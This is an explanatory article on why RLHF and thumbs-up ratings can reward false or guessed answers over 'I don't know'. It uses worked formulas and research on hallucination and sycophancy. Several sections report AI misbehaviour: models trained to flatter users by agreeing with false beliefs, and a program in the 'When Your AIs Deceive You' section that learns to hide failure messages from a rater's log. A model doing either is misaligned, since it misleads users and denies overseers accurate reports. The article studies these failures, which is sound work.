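# Why human thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback can reward false or unknown statements by language models

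## How does a thumbs-up change a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. In one of the later stages of building a model, people read its answers and mark the ones they prefer, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the answers are called raters, whether a company pays them or they are users clicking a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply.

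RLHF made language models much easier to use, and in some tests it also made them more truthful. But raters can reward only what they notice, and a fluent false statement may look exactly like a true one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. They asked three times and told the model to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

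All three dates are hallucinations, which are plausible statements by a model that are false or have no basis in what it knows or was given. The model could have abstained by writing "I don't know", or hedged by marking its answer as uncertain, as in "Possibly in the autumn, but I'm not sure." Hedges help a reader only if they match how likely the answer is to be right, which is called calibration. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model labels "70% sure", about 70% are right.

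### Where the wrong date comes from

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this text is labeled true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from.

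That is enough for a model to learn spelling, which follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. A model that has processed many thousands of biographies will put a high probability on some date after the words "was born on", but if a person's birthday appeared once or never, very little in the training text favours the right date over the other 364. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pressure for idealised, error-free data, so it doesn't depend on mistakes in the text. The model therefore tends to produce false dates before anyone rates its answers, and the ratings can weaken or strengthen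 that tendency.

A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of how to train a model to answer them. It describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. When the researchers asked their starting model, GPT-3, what a certain list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. They therefore hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good replies, called demonstrations, and trained GPT-3 on these in much the same way as on web text. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts. Afterwards, the model replies to a question with something in the form of an answer. However, so few demonstrations do little to teach the model facts about people they never mention.

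### Collecting the judgments

The fine-tuned model now gets the Kalai question. It draws its words at random from the likely continuations, so it can reply "3 July" on one run and "I don't know" on the next. Raters therefore have different answers to judge.

One method is to show raters several replies together and ask which is better. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine at a time; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. This only orders the answers. As Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the answers it was compared with. If a rater has to choose between "3 July" and "15 June" and both are wrong, a false date wins. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers have often reduced this to a win or loss before training.

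A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, by contrast, rates a single reply. It takes one click, so companies can collect many of them. *KTO* (2024), which presents a method for training on such yes/no signals, describes them as more abundant than comparisons, and cheaper and faster to collect. But a user who sees only "3 July" can't choose "I don't know" over it.

It also matters who judges the answers. Annotators are people a company hires and instructs. The InstructGPT contractors passed a screening test, followed detailed guidelines and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The researchers asked them to consider truthfulness and generally to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge. But when goals conflicted, the researchers had annotators prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

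User feedback comes with no such instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on replies from Meta's chatbot. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. OpenAI has also used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, as it recounts in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users have an advantage over annotators because they know what they meant by the question, but nobody has asked them to check the answer.

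### From judgments to a score

Training requires ratings for far more answers than people can read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to rate answers in their place. It takes a question and an answer and returns one number, r. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a fine-tuned language model by replacing the final layer, which is used to choose words, with one that outputs a score.

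Raters in a comparison never supply such a number, only choices. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, by two points 88%, and by three points 95%. Because the predictions depend only on the difference between scores, adding ten to every score would not change them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the InstructGPT team set it so that the human-written demonstrations scored zero on average.

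To fit the reward model, an algorithm works backwards from the choices to the scores. For each recorded comparison it computes a penalty, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two answers have the same score, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher and rises to 1.31 if the rejected answer does. The algorithm adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the average penalty over all comparisons as small as possible. Suppose that 73 of 100 raters preferred "3 July" to "I don't know". The average penalty for these ratings is smallest when "3 July" scores about one point higher, so the reward model tends towards that gap. It also scores answers that no rater has seen, based on their similarity to answers that raters have seen.

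The reward model can learn from thumbs without paired replies. It is trained to predict the chance of approval directly, as P(approved) = sigmoid(r(A)), just as a spam filter is trained to separate junk from ordinary mail. Han and colleagues fitted such a model to a million replies, marked 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. Users left hearts on one message in a thousand, so most of the zeros came from users who did not react. The team over-sampled the replies with hearts until they made up a tenth of the data. The same system had a separate reward model for helpfulness, which the team fitted to annotators' comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula.

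### From the score to a changed model

Now the language model itself changes. It writes answers to a large set of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The quantity that the algorithm tries to maximise is

average r(answer) − β × (divergence of the new model from the original)

The "original" model is the fine-tuned model before RLHF. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new model has moved from it. To compute the divergence, we take answers that the new model produces, work out how many times more likely each has become, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if nothing has changed. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes this change, so a small β gives the reward model's scores more influence.

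Without the penalty, the model could start producing kinds of text that the reward model can't score reliably. According to Lambert, training too hard on a reward can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in an extremely wrong answer. As of 2026, most RLHF systems include the penalty.

The objective has an exact solution:

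new probability of A = original probability of A × exp(r(A)/β) ÷ Z

In the best possible model, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then divided by a number Z, the same for every answer, so that the probabilities add up to one. Lambert proves this by rearranging the objective into −β times the divergence between the new model and this reweighted distribution, plus a term that training cannot affect. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the new model matches the reweighted distribution.

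The table uses invented numbers to show the effect. It assumes that the original model has only three replies to the Kalai question, and that raters cannot tell which date is right but prefer a date to "I don't know" by the 73-to-27 margin above. Real raters may or may not have this preference.

| Answer | Original probability | Score r | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
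| "3 July" (false) | 20% | 1 | 38% | 76% |
| The correct autumn date | 5% | 1 | 10% | 19% |
| "I don't know" | 75% | 0 | 52% | 5% |

At the smaller β, the model names a date 95% of the time, up from 25%, although more than a quarter of the raters would have preferred it to abstain. The dates it names are no more accurate than before. The false date is still four times as likely as the true one, as it was after pretraining, because training multiplies the probabilities of two answers with the same score by the same factor.

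In practice, nobody computes the solution directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement-learning algorithms instead approach the solution in small steps. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can also optimize the same objective by training the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

A single click does not change the language model by itself. In the system that Han and colleagues describe, a heart becomes one of a million lines in a dataset. A reward model learns from the dataset, and the language model then trains against the reward model for a day or two on 256 processors. The click can also affect answers to other questions, because all answers depend on the same parameters. InstructGPT, for example, got better at following instructions in some languages and on programming tasks, even though these made up a tiny part of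 its fine-tuning data. Approval for a confident date in one conversation can plausibly make confident dates more likely in others.

### True, approved, predicted

A rater may approve or disapprove of "3 July" whether or not it is true, and the reward model may predict more or less approval than the rater gives. Only the predicted approval enters the training formula.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward model as an estimate of a hidden standard by which people judge answers, based on a limited amount of feedback. The estimate is rough. In the InstructGPT project, reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices of annotators whose judgments they were trained on, and about 70% of other annotators' choices. This is close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with one another, about 73%.

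More ratings, or more careful ones, would help the reward model predict what raters approve of, but more ratings alone would not make raters any better at approving only true statements. If raters could not tell which date was correct, a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would still score "3 July" as high as the correct date.

Training can also reward accuracy in other ways. Lambert notes that for mathematics problems, developers can automatically build comparisons in which a correct solution beats an incorrect one. OpenAI says it considers several things when it sets rewards, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Raters also catch errors when they have the means to check. On tasks such as summarising, where a reply should contain only information from the supplied text, annotators could compare the reply with that text, and InstructGPT made up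 information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A rater who gets the Kalai question must already know the date or look it up.

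## When does a wrong answer earn more approval than "I don't know"?

Suppose the rater does neither and judges "3 July" by how it reads. Whether the model gains by guessing then depends on the probability p that its answer is right, and on the shares of right answers (c), wrong answers (m, the miss rate) and abstentions (a) that raters approve.

A model that answers gets a thumbs-up with probability

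pc + (1 − p)m

and a model that abstains gets one with probability a. As long as raters approve right answers more often than wrong ones, so that c is greater than m, answering pays whenever p is above the threshold

(a − m) / (c − m)

If c = 0.9, m = 0.6 and a = 0.4, the threshold is −0.67. Probabilities can't be negative, so answering always earns more approval on average than saying "I don't know". An answer that is certain to be false wins approval 60% of the time, against 40% for "I don't know". A random guess at Kalai's birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, wins approval 60.1% of the time, and almost all of that approval comes from raters who missed the error.

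If raters caught nine wrong answers in ten, m would fall to 0.1 and the threshold would rise to 0.375. The birthday guess would then earn about 10% approval, far less than abstaining. However, the model would still earn more approval by answering than by abstaining on a question it had only a 40% chance of getting right.

These rates are invented. Real miss rates depend on the task and on how much time raters have. The table keeps c at 0.9 and shows how sure the model must be before answering gets more approval than "I don't know".

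| Miss rate m | Raters never approve "I don't know" (a = 0) | a = 0.4 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | even a sure falsehood pays | even a sure falsehood pays | 33% |
| 0.3 | even a sure falsehood pays | 17% | 67% |
| 0.1 | even a sure falsehood pays | 38% | 75% |
| 0 | any chance above zero | 44% | 78% |

Most users never rate anything, but low participation alone does not move the threshold. If only one reader in a thousand reacts, c, m and a all shrink by the same factor. The threshold moves if people react to some kinds of answer more than others. Han and colleagues counted every reply without a heart as a zero, so in data like theirs an "I don't know" that users ignored would look the same as one they disliked.

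The formula assumes one miss rate for every question, although raters probably catch a wrong capital city more often than a wrong birthday. It also leaves out hedged answers. A model can only follow the threshold if something in its computation tracks p. Without such a signal, it would tend to answer every question or none, depending on which received more approval on average.

### A perfect checker can still reward guessing

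Guessing can earn more approval than "I don't know" even when the rater makes no mistakes. If a rater never approves a false answer but gives no credit for "I don't know" either, m and a are both zero, and so is the threshold. A guess at someone's birthday then earns approval about once in 400 tries, while "I don't know" earns none.

Undetected errors and the lack of credit for abstention are therefore separate faults, and a developer can fix one without fixing the other. If raters approve 40% of abstentions, even perfect checking raises the threshold only to 44%.

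Kalai and colleagues examine credit for abstention in benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, rather than in human ratings. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention (c = 1, m = 0 and a = 0 in the notation above). Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining.

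They looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but even its instructions suggest that an abstention may score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Four of the ten use language models as graders, which may occasionally mark a wrong guess as correct.

Benchmark scores influence which model a company builds and releases, although they don't enter the RLHF formula. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues point out that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by these scores. In their example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of the questions and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstains and makes far fewer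 errors.

One simple fix, tested on four leading models, has the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. For GPT-5, the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. But accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, because the model sometimes abstained when its first answer was right. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would keep the original, which gave about three times as many wrong answers.

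Unlike these benchmarks, human raters can approve of an honest "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that have reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) gives more direct evidence of what happens when training gives no credit for abstaining. The team trained four small open models on competition mathematics, using a program to check the final answers. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The team then posed problems that lacked necessary information, such as one that gave the average of some numbers but not how many there were. Training had reduced the rate at which models declined to answer, in some cases by 80% or more. Afterwards, the models declined at most 2% of the problems in the team's own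 test set, despite instructions to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

When the team replaced a tenth of the training problems with unsolvable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point, three of the four models declined between 73% and 90% of the test problems, while the smallest declined 1%. The training also led models to decline factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by a few points. A problem with missing information differs from a fact that the model never learned, and no human rated the answers. But the reward came from an automatic check against known answers, so undetected errors are an unlikely explanation for the guessing.

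Commercial models vary widely in how they handle such questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models 3,000 questions about invented entities, events after the models' training, obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. The models scored from 0.31 to 0.81 on a measure that combines how often a model declines to answer, how often it avoids outright falsehoods and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. An incentive to guess may well act on all of these models, but it evidently doesn't determine how any one of them behaves.

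### How training enlarges a preference

The threshold determines which way approval pushes a model. The size of the push depends on β, the weight on staying close to the original model.

Suppose that a model has only two possible answers to a question, a confident falsehood and a hedged truth, and that it originally gives the falsehood 20% of the time. Raters choose the falsehood in 70% of comparisons. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, it then scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, more than the truth. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), so the odds of the falsehood against the truth change as follows:

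new odds = old odds × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

With β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 5.4. The old odds of 1 to 4 become about 1.36 to 1, and the model now gives the falsehood 58% of the time. With the same rater preference, it would do so 37% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 0.25.

By the same arithmetic, if raters had chosen the hedged truth 70% of the time, training with β = 0.5 would have cut the falsehood from 20% to about 4%. RLHF amplifies whichever preference raters have, which may partly explain why it has made models more truthful on questions where raters can recognise a false answer.

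Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and training has no penalty for moving away from the original model, the best possible model gives that answer every time. With the penalty, a narrow majority matters much less. At a penalty strength of β = 0.5, a 51% preference moves a model from an even split to only 52%. But Xiao and colleagues show that the penalty also biases the trained model toward the original model's preferences, even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

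A different proposed penalty makes the model's answers match the raters' proportions. This could help where people reasonably disagree, as they do about restaurant menus, but it would not help with facts. In the example above, a model that matched the raters exactly would give the falsehood 70% of the time.

These calculations assume that training reaches the exact optimum and that the reward model is right about what raters prefer, but neither holds in practice. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a small enough error in the reward model on test data guarantees a good result. For any fixed error, however, there are realistic datasets on which training can still end badly, mainly because it moves the model away from the kinds of answer in the data. They found similar problems when training included the kind of penalty RLHF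 uses. The real shift could therefore be larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

### When agreement beats correction

A rater may approve a false statement because it agrees with what the user said. Agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes it more common. A larger β means stronger pressure in their paper but weaker pressure here, so the formulas below restate their result with the β used so far.

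Take a question in which the user expresses a false belief, and let q be the share of the original model's answers that agree with it. Training changes this share by

q(1 − q) × (E_agree − E_correct) / Z

Here E_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's agreeing answers, E_correct is the same average over its other answers, and Z is again the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the confident falsehood in the last example is the agreeing answer, E_agree is 5.4, E_correct is 1 and Z is 1.9. The share of agreeing answers rises by 38 percentage points, from 20% to 58%, as before.

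Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when E_agree is larger than E_correct. The factor q(1 − q) keeps the change small if the original model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Under the same conditions, a model that originally agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time would agree about 5% of the time. The formula holds for any property an answer either has or lacks, so it also applies to naming a date instead of abstaining.

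If the optimization pressure is light, only the average scores matter, so agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. When the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly, this difference equals the average log-odds that they choose an agreeing answer over a correction.

Training can make agreement rarer even when raters usually prefer it. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 63% of comparisons overall, but the absurd answers lower its average score below that of the corrections, so very light training would make agreement rarer. At β = 1, however, E_agree is 2.1 and E_correct is 1, so agreement becomes more common, because training removes nearly all the absurd answers and leaves the persuasive ones.

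Heavy training on feedback can also favour the truth. Shapira and colleagues give a case in which most corrections score poorly but a few score extremely well. Light training then increases agreement with the user, but heavy training reduces it because the model comes to favour those few high-scoring corrections.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above a correction. They took factual questions and added a misleading hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored all of them with small public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons. The answers written for accuracy scored higher on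 average for most prompts, but the answers written to support the user scored higher for roughly 30–40%.

The team then checked whether the scores predicted behaviour. They had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers selects more strongly for what the score rewards. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell where it had favoured correction. The same model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

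The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of these changes. An answer written under an instruction to support the user may also sound warmer or more assured, and the team did not control for length or strength of sentiment. The prompts include "What is your favorite color?", where it is unclear what correcting the user would mean. The reward models had 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

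Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias may be stronger when the person who asked the question rates the answer. Someone who holds a false belief will tend to miss an error that repeats it, whereas an independent annotator may not share the belief. If this is right, a thumbs-up from a user is riskier than one from an annotator when the question contains a mistaken assumption.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

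A chatbot may read several web pages before it replies, but the user who rates the reply sees only the reply. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues study what RLHF produces when raters judge from such a partial view.

In the paper's main example, a program has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log of the results. The program can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log shows nothing about the second installation, the rater doesn't know whether the program skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

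Suppose, with invented values, that a skipped installation is worth 0 to the rater, a failure with an error message −1 and a hidden failure −3. If the rater thinks there is a probability h that silence means a hidden failure, silence looks worth −3h, so hiding the error looks better than reporting it whenever h is below one third. A trusting rater therefore rewards the outcome they would like least if they knew about it. Lang and colleagues derived similar thresholds for their own example, and in simulations the trained program switched behaviour exactly where they had predicted.

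Their general result follows from a simple identity. For any way of behaving,

how good it looks = how good it is + overestimation − underestimation

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which the rater judges too high or too low. RLHF maximises how good the behaviour looks. Suppose the result looks better than the truly best behaviour but is in fact worse. Then overestimation must have risen, or underestimation must have fallen, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a model looks better by raising overestimation, and overjustification when it lowers underestimation at a cost to the real task.

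In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who worked on the proof, explained the difference to Filan with a story about his parents telling him to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the furniture is deceptive inflation, while carrying the broom past his parents as they try to watch television, so that they see him working, is overjustification. Emmons says the definition assumes nothing about what a model thinks or intends. If hidden errors bring more approval, training makes them more common through trial and error alone.

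In question answering, raters who overestimate replies have a high miss rate. For example, a user may approve a reply that misreports a web page because they never open the page. Raters who underestimate replies lower c, the approval of right answers. If they distrust a short correct reply, the model may gain approval by adding pages of evidence that they would rather not read.

The theorem assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that raters choose according to a formula like Bradley–Terry, and that the same events always look the same to them. Lang and colleagues consider the assumption about how raters choose optimistic, and expect real problems to be at least as bad. The raters they model also don't know how the language model generally behaves. A rater who knew this and reasoned perfectly would not be misled by the silent log, and on average would judge the behaviour to be as good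 as it is, but Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic. The simulations covered only two small installation tasks with an artificial rater, so they don't measure how often chatbots hide failures.

One possible remedy is to give the training algorithm information about what the rater could see and would have believed. In four test cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this led to the best behaviour in three. The method requires a model of the rater's beliefs, which nobody has for real users. Even with such a model, ratings may not contain enough information to work out what the user values. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program was set to hide errors, so no number of ratings can show how much more the user values one than the other.

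## Why does feedback reward claims the model does not know to be true?

Raters also can't see whether the model knew the answer it gave. Here, a model "knows" a fact if it reliably gives the right answer however the question is asked. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so it was evidently guessing, but someone who rates a single reply sees only one date. If that date happens to be right, a rater who looks it up will approve it, just as they would approve a birthday that appeared on a thousand web pages in the training text. A question is unfamiliar if the model did not learn its answer in pretraining.

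Lucky guesses earn approval more often when the answer is easier to guess. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions, answers those correctly 95% of the time, and guesses at the other half. If the questions ask for birthdays, about 0.3% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. If they are yes-or-no questions, about a third are, and a rater who never makes a mistake will approve all of these lucky guesses.

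Unlike training on demonstrations, RLHF penalizes wrong guesses, and the approval threshold determines whether the penalty is enough to discourage guessing.

### How a correct demonstration can teach guessing

In April 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave a talk on why chatbots make things up. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman described the facts a model picks up in pretraining as a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning to use that graph to produce answers. If a demonstration asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi", which the model already has as a fact, the model learns to give the answer it has. But suppose another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo", and this title never appeared in the pretraining text. The answer is correct, but the model learns to produce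 a film title without knowing it.

During fine-tuning, the algorithm makes "Solo" more probable after the question. It can do this by storing the new fact, or by making film titles in general more probable after questions about films, whether or not the model has information about the film. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, an essay that expands on Schulman's talk, observes that memorising the one answer does little harm but also little good, since nobody can write a demonstration for every question. Developers want the model to generalise, but the habit it generalises from the Han Solo example is making up a title.

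People who write demonstrations could avoid this if they knew what the model knew, but they usually don't. Schulman expected the same problem when one model writes the demonstrations for another. Alpaca, a popular method at the time, trained small models on the answers of larger ones. Schulman predicted that the small models would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more.

The mismatch can be described more exactly. Let h stand for whatever the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't, such as the date on someone's birth certificate. A model that imitates the demonstrator as well as possible gives each answer with probability

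P(answer) = sum over all h of P(answer | h) × P(h)

This is the same as picking a value of h at random, weighted by the probability the model assigns it, then answering as if it were established. A demonstrator who has the birth certificate states the date without hedging, so the model's best imitation is to pick a plausible date and state it the same way. A reader can't tell from the reply that the model lacked the certificate.

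A demonstrator may also know less than the model. If they write "I don't know" in response to a question the model could answer, the model learns to withhold what it knows. Similarly, a person who is good at mental arithmetic will rarely demonstrate using a calculator, so a model that is worse at arithmetic learns not to use one either. Making the model more capable doesn't solve the problem, because the error comes from any mismatch between what the demonstrator knows and what the model knows.

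### Training on facts the model lacks

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a testable prediction that a model would fall back on a blind guess learned in training whenever it was given an unfamiliar question. If a model can't work out the answers to some of its training questions, it can still lower its average penalty on them by learning a single guess, which is the mix of answers that fits those questions best when their content is ignored.

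They tested this mainly on Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA. They put each trivia question to the pretrained model 12 times and classed it as unfamiliar if more than six of the answers were wrong.

Researchers trained two models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first model's training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while in the second's they were always B or C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the first model came to choosing evenly among all four letters, and the closer the second came to choosing evenly between B and C. On familiar questions, both models tended to choose the right answer.

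The trivia experiment is closer to the Han Solo example. When every training question came with its true answer, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the team replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly said "I don't know" instead. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions, the model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. So a developer who adds "I don't know" answers to the demonstrations without matching them to unfamiliar questions should not expect the model to abstain mainly on the questions it can't answer.

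Readers who commented on Goldberg's essay had objected that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters should simply add "Solo" to its knowledge. More recent experiments suggest that it does, but that it also makes the model less accurate on other facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't, then tested them on known facts that weren't in the training data. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on these facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the team trained it on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

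Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, got a similar result with invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They first trained a model on facts about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about others. When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as degree subject, were about new people, the model's accuracy on that attribute for the original people fell by more than half. Its accuracy on other attributes also fell, but by less.

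The proportion of unknown facts mattered less than whether the training data also included known facts of the same type. When Dang and colleagues kept some known degree subjects in the data, accuracy fell slowly as they added unknown ones. When they removed the known subjects, even a small number of unknown ones reduced accuracy severely. The affected models also gave less weight to the person's name when producing an answer. This closely resembles the behavior Schulman described, of supplying something of the right type without looking up the particular case. Adding a small amount of known material near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy.

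Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a habit of answering without knowledge is the main cause. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with names that resemble real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were just learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds of name should do similar harm. But after a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points with the city-like names and by at most 4 with the codes. In a test with 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily as the invented names became more like real ones, from about 2 points to 10. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly overwrite or disturb the stored facts most similar to them.

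This is good evidence about forgetting but weaker evidence against Schulman's claim. In their paper, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, whereas the Han Solo example concerns questions it could never answer. A model might also learn to guess only when it sees a random code, and a test on Milan wouldn't detect that. The trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues tests that claim of Schulman's more directly and supports it.

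The effect also appears with ordinary training data, but it is far smaller than in experiments where half the facts are new. Lin, Gao and colleagues observed that the standard procedure of demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning often leads models to state more false facts, and they too traced part of the problem to unfamiliar knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, the kind of data Schulman had warned about. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, but only about 2.5 points below its starting level. When they added a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, much like the β penalty in RLHF, accuracy ended 1.7 points below its peak.

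### Goldberg's case for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning might discourage the guessing that imitation can teach, because it scores answers the model produces itself. The model isn't shown the film's name, "Solo", and if it doesn't know the name, it will usually produce a wrong one. Goldberg argues that invented answers may sometimes be right by luck but will get bad scores in the long run, so the model does better by relying on what it knows or by abstaining. Goldberg limits the argument to questions the model has to answer from memory. It doesn't cover summaries, where the supplied text contains the information, or stories, where the model is supposed to invent.

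The argument holds only if the scorer notices that the invented answers are wrong. If raters approve 60% of wrong answers, as in the example above, bad guesses do not score badly in the long run.

Schulman also favoured reinforcement learning, proposing in the talk that it follow demonstrations in which the model expresses uncertainty, questions a premise or admits an error, to teach the model when to do so. But he recognised that raters may lack the information to check a claim. The Decoder reports him saying that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers are even harder to check, since one wrong line may appear among a hundred correct ones.

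Schulman also pointed out that a reward model trained on rankings gives little information about how much better one answer is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer over the other. If 95% of raters prefer a correct answer to one with a trivial slip, and 95% prefer it to one with a dangerous error, the two flawed answers get the same score.

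Goldberg names two further obstacles. If a model never answers "I don't know", the scorer can't reward that answer, so developers may first have to train the model on examples of it. Once the model has learned to answer this way, it may do so too often. Goldberg suggests high scores for correct answers, fairly low ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors, but expects the balance to be hard to get right.

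### What happened with InstructGPT

InstructGPT is an early test case because OpenAI measured the same family of models before and after each stage of training. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, reported hallucination rates of 41% for GPT-3, 8% after training on demonstrations and 17% after RLHF. (The 21% mentioned earlier is the research paper's figure for RLHF.) The rate fell sharply after demonstrations and rose again after RLHF, which is the opposite of what Schulman and Goldberg would lead one to expect.

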